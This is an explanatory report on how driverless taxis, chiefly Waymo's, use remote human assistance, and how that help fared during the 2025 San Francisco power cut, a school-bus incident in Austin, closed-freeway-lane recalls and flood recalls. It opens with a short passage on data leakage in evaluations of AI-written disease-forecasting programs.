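Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced this 11 per cent improvement to corrections in the data. The AI-written programs used the corrected figures, while the ensemble's members had only the first reports. The programs and the ensemble did equally well where corrections changed the latest figure by 1 per cent or less, but the programs appeared 31 per cent better where corrections changed it by more than 25 per cent.

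A later version of the system competed in real time, which removed this advantage. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that it consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus in the 2025–26 season. According to Bracher and Funk, it came first for all three diseases. The new version averaged many AI-written models instead of selecting one, but its designers also changed other parts of the method, so its success does not show how much the averaging contributed.

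## The record of remote human help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi may have only seconds to decide whether to carry on, stop or request help. With no driver on board to take over, its human fallback is usually remote assistance, meaning advice from a person elsewhere.

### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Their replies form a single file that opens with a letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The file also contains a letter from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. According to Waymo's letter, when a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a pool of human agents. An available agent certified for that kind of question replies with a fact or advice, then returns to the pool. Questions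 range from whether the car is clean to how it could get round an obstacle.

The software stays in control of the car while it waits for an agent's answer, and it keeps trying to resolve the situation. Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Some requests are precautions, sent when the car could confidently proceed without help. The software can also reject an agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross it.

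Other companies arrange remote help differently. A Motional car stops, proposes a plan and asks an agent to approve it or suggest another. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets agents drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. Waymo has a tool that could move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

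Remote agents are under less time pressure than drivers who must take over from inside a car, because the software still handles collision avoidance. But Waymo's agents do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. They learn of a problem only if the car sends a request, so a car whose software is confidently wrong gets no help, just as the pink e-cigarette at the waste-sorting plant never reached the worker.

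### What the companies disclosed

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based entirely in the United States handled collisions and other complex events.

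*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the seven companies' replies, compares the one-way delays, in milliseconds, in sending information between cars and agents.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 | None |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | None |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | None |
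| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | None |
| Zoox | Not given in the report | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None | None |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious risk. They would be if the agents were driving, but they matter less for advice. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The full wait for a Waymo agent's answer, including the time to look at the scene and reply, averages "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the car would travel about 70 metres. Agents therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, wherever they are based. The letters and the report don't give the longest wait when many cars ask at once, which would be a more useful figure for a car that has stopped to ask.

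All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, because the software resolves most of them without human help. It also said that requests per mile had fallen but did not give the rate.

Waymo has a point about the raw number, because a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one. But Markey also asked what share of the requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. Staffing figures give only an upper limit on how often agents answered requests. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If an answer took 30 seconds, the agents could have answered at most one request for every 2.8 miles.

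### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The main account of how Waymo's cars responded is the company's own, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The software already had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, but cars sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm this choice.

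Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent a spike of confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic. As the power cut continued and the city urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

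Dark traffic signals were a familiar kind of case that suddenly became far more common, which is closer to label shift than to the arrival of a new class. The software may have handled nearly all of them correctly and still overwhelmed the remote staff with requests for help.

The stalled cars also show that stopping is not always safe. One car waiting at a junction for an answer is a small nuisance, but dozens can block a street that fire engines need, even though each car has done the cautious thing.

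Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and it says they worked well in smaller power cuts. After the larger one, it began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

Giving cars information about the power cut is better than a general instruction to ask less often, because a known outage in the district explains a dark signal that might otherwise justify a request for help. The change still removes some human checks in conditions that are unusual for the car. Whether that is wise depends on how often an agent's answer had changed what a car did. If it almost never had, most requests were false alarms and, like those of the anomaly detector described earlier, took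 more attention than they were worth. Waymo's account does not include that figure or the number of the 7,000 crossings that followed a confirmation.

### Why the queue grows so fast

A backlog can form even when a company has plenty of agents for an ordinary day. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. The company's 3,000 cars normally each ask for help once an hour, but a power cut makes 1,000 cars in one city each ask every four minutes.

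| | Requests a minute, normal | Requests a minute, power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars in the affected city | 17 | 250 |
| 2,000 cars elsewhere | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 50 | 283 |
| Agents can answer | 140 | 140 |
| Growth of the queue | None | 143 |

On a normal day, the agents are busy about a third of the time. If the cars' requests were independent of each other, they would almost never fill the remaining capacity by chance, because the number of requests would usually stay within about 14 of the average of 50 a minute. The power cut makes every car in the city need help for the same reason, so the requests arrive together. Correlation harms an ensemble in much the same way, because its members are most useful when they fail at different times.

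The queue would not keep growing at 143 requests a minute, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Suppose each car in the city drives for four minutes after an answer before needing another, and all requests join one queue. The wait then settles at about five minutes, with about 560 of the city's 1,000 cars waiting at any moment. Cars in other cities also wait about five minutes, although nothing has changed on their streets.

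The company could clear this queue by doubling the number of agents to 142, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Halving the time per answer would almost be enough, but it might cause more mistakes. If the cars in the city requested help every ten minutes instead of every four, total requests would fall to 133 a minute, just within the agents' capacity. Waymo's change after the power cut resembles this last option.

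A company can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will make fewer taxis available, bring in more agents or move requests to another centre if necessary. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. This method is sensible for ordinary days, but it would not have predicted the demand that Saturday. Waymo's four centres can take over each other's work if one fails, which protects against a loss of agents more than a surge in demand.

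### The school bus in Austin

A remote helper's answer has to be correct as well as quick. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an automated vehicle passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

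An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human driver passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody was hurt.

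The car stopped in a safe place, identified what it was unsure about and asked a clear question, as designers of human fallback want. The human agent then gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's account, released in March 2026 while the agency was still investigating the cause, does not explain the mistake or describe what the agent could see.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks likely. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan, and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter when the bus stood still while several cars went past. The connection could have been unusually slow that morning, but the agent may simply have misread the scene.

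The case is also evidence against all seven companies' assurance that a car's software will ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is reasonable when the software has good evidence of its own, as with the cyclist in the suggested path, but much weaker when the agent is advising because the software is unsure.

A better design might treat the agent's answer as one piece of evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance of an active school bus at 90 per cent, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 900 involve an active bus, and agents wrongly answer "no" in 18 of them. They rightly answer "no" in 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "no" answers, or about 16 per cent, are wrong. If the car needed a "no" from a second agent before moving, and the two agents' errors were independent, about 0.4 per cent of the double "no" answers would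 be wrong. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. The car could also wait, since the bus will eventually move off.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so ordinary drivers did no better on that street. But a trained agent who has to answer one question should do better than a driver in a hurry.

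### School buses before and after the software fix

Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, usually fixed by an update that the company sends to its own cars. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo explained that its cars had a long-standing feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

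The shift came from Waymo's own update, which gave an old rule new inputs. The buses and the feature had not changed. The report describes a car acting on a mistaken conclusion and does not mention a request for help. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It found the first case on 22 September through its own monitoring and had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November, eight weeks later. The Austin school district counted 19 cases, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off times.

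The January case came after that update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That suggests improvement, though police don't issue a citation for every violation.

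### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance can't correct a mistake in time if the car doesn't stop or ask first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of 13 times in spring 2026 when its cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

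Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its software may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first possibility is a failure to detect unfamiliar conditions. A better detector would not be enough to fix the second, because a car could recognise the cones and still drive between them.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Human drivers also miss signs, but they differ in experience and attention, so a confusing layout will mislead only some of them. Cars with the same software are more like identical members of an ensemble. A layout that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, which makes these entries common-mode failures.

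Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix cases and again after those in the Bay Area. In June it began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a construction zone. The closure information is a useful form of human input because it doesn't depend on the car noticing that something is wrong. The remote assistance comes too late to keep the car away from the workers, though it may get the car out sooner.

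Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, but closed-lane incidents recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the next recall filing, which lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates one of the most serious to 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The lower count in autumn doesn't prove that the June update worked, because freeway mileage may also have changed.

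California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and judged that earlier corrective measures had not been enough (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume. The recall that followed covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet and 50% more than in February. Waymo had not found a permanent remedy by late November, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

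### Police who change the rules

Another incident behind the ban involved a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them. Unlike closed lanes, traffic breaks have no signs or cones. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

This is close to concept shift, because overtaking a slow vehicle is normally allowed and the police had temporarily made it wrong. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break too, but slowing down and staying behind the police. One driver's memory is not a fair test, but it illustrates how a driver who doesn't understand the manoeuvre can still see that following is safer than overtaking. The car could have taken the same precaution without waiting for an agent.

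On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car had apparently recognised the instruction but no longer applied it once the officer was hidden. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

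Floods revealed a different problem with how the cars respond to hazards they detect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The interim remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, was to update the cars' maps and restrict driving in bad weather.

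The most reliable fallback for both freeways and floods was to withdraw the cars from those conditions altogether. People made that decision for the whole fleet, much as the CDC did when it stopped publishing case forecasts. This approach doesn't require a warning from the individual car or an agent's response within seconds. But it comes only after the first failures, and it stops service on every road or day it covers, including the many on which the cars would have driven well.

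### Waymo's crash record

These failures occurred in a small part of Waymo's driving. In its letter to Markey, the company reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By September 2026 it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026.

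Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places is the right kind of test. If the figures are even roughly right, Waymo's cars are no more dangerous than human drivers overall, despite the incidents described here. But the figures are Waymo's own, and they do not separate the effect of remote assistance from that of the software.

An average over all miles is also a poor measure of safety in rare conditions. Suppose the cars crash at a tenth of the human rate on 999 miles out of 1,000, and at ten times the human rate on the remaining mile, where something unusual happens. If human drivers crash equally often in both conditions, the cars still have 89 per cent fewer crashes overall, compared with 90 per cent fewer if the unusual mile were as safe as the rest. Even a severe weakness under distribution shift could therefore barely change the total. To measure it, Waymo would have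 to report crashes and near misses separately for conditions such as power cuts, construction zones and floods.

A lack of collisions is also limited evidence, because two dozen entries into closed lanes are too few to show how often one would end in a serious crash. Waymo's software can still brake for a child or a construction worker after it has wrongly passed a bus or entered a closed lane, which makes such mistakes less dangerous than they look. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's summary of its inquiry lists one injury.

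### Rules on remote assistance

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. Companies therefore chose their own limits on delays, ratios of agents to cars and qualifications for agents. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad.

Some narrower rules apply. Zoox wrote to Markey that California sets training requirements for remote agents, and that its federal exemption to operate a purpose-built taxi also imposes training and reporting requirements. Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA. In 2023, an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a voluntary best practice that distinguishes advice from remote driving and covers how agents should be trained and how they should respond to requests.

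In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against that best practice. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that its policies and practices complied. Waymo says they examined training, daily operations and whether agents were in fact advising the cars instead of driving them. Waymo's letter doesn't report any audit results on how often agents answer wrongly or how long cars wait during a surge.

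Regulators have mostly acted after something went wrong, through investigations, recalls and, in California, a restriction on Waymo's permit. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations from its school-bus investigation, but it cannot make companies follow them. There is no federal standard for response times, so a company could leave hundreds of cars waiting for answers in the next power cut without breaking any federal rule on remote assistance.
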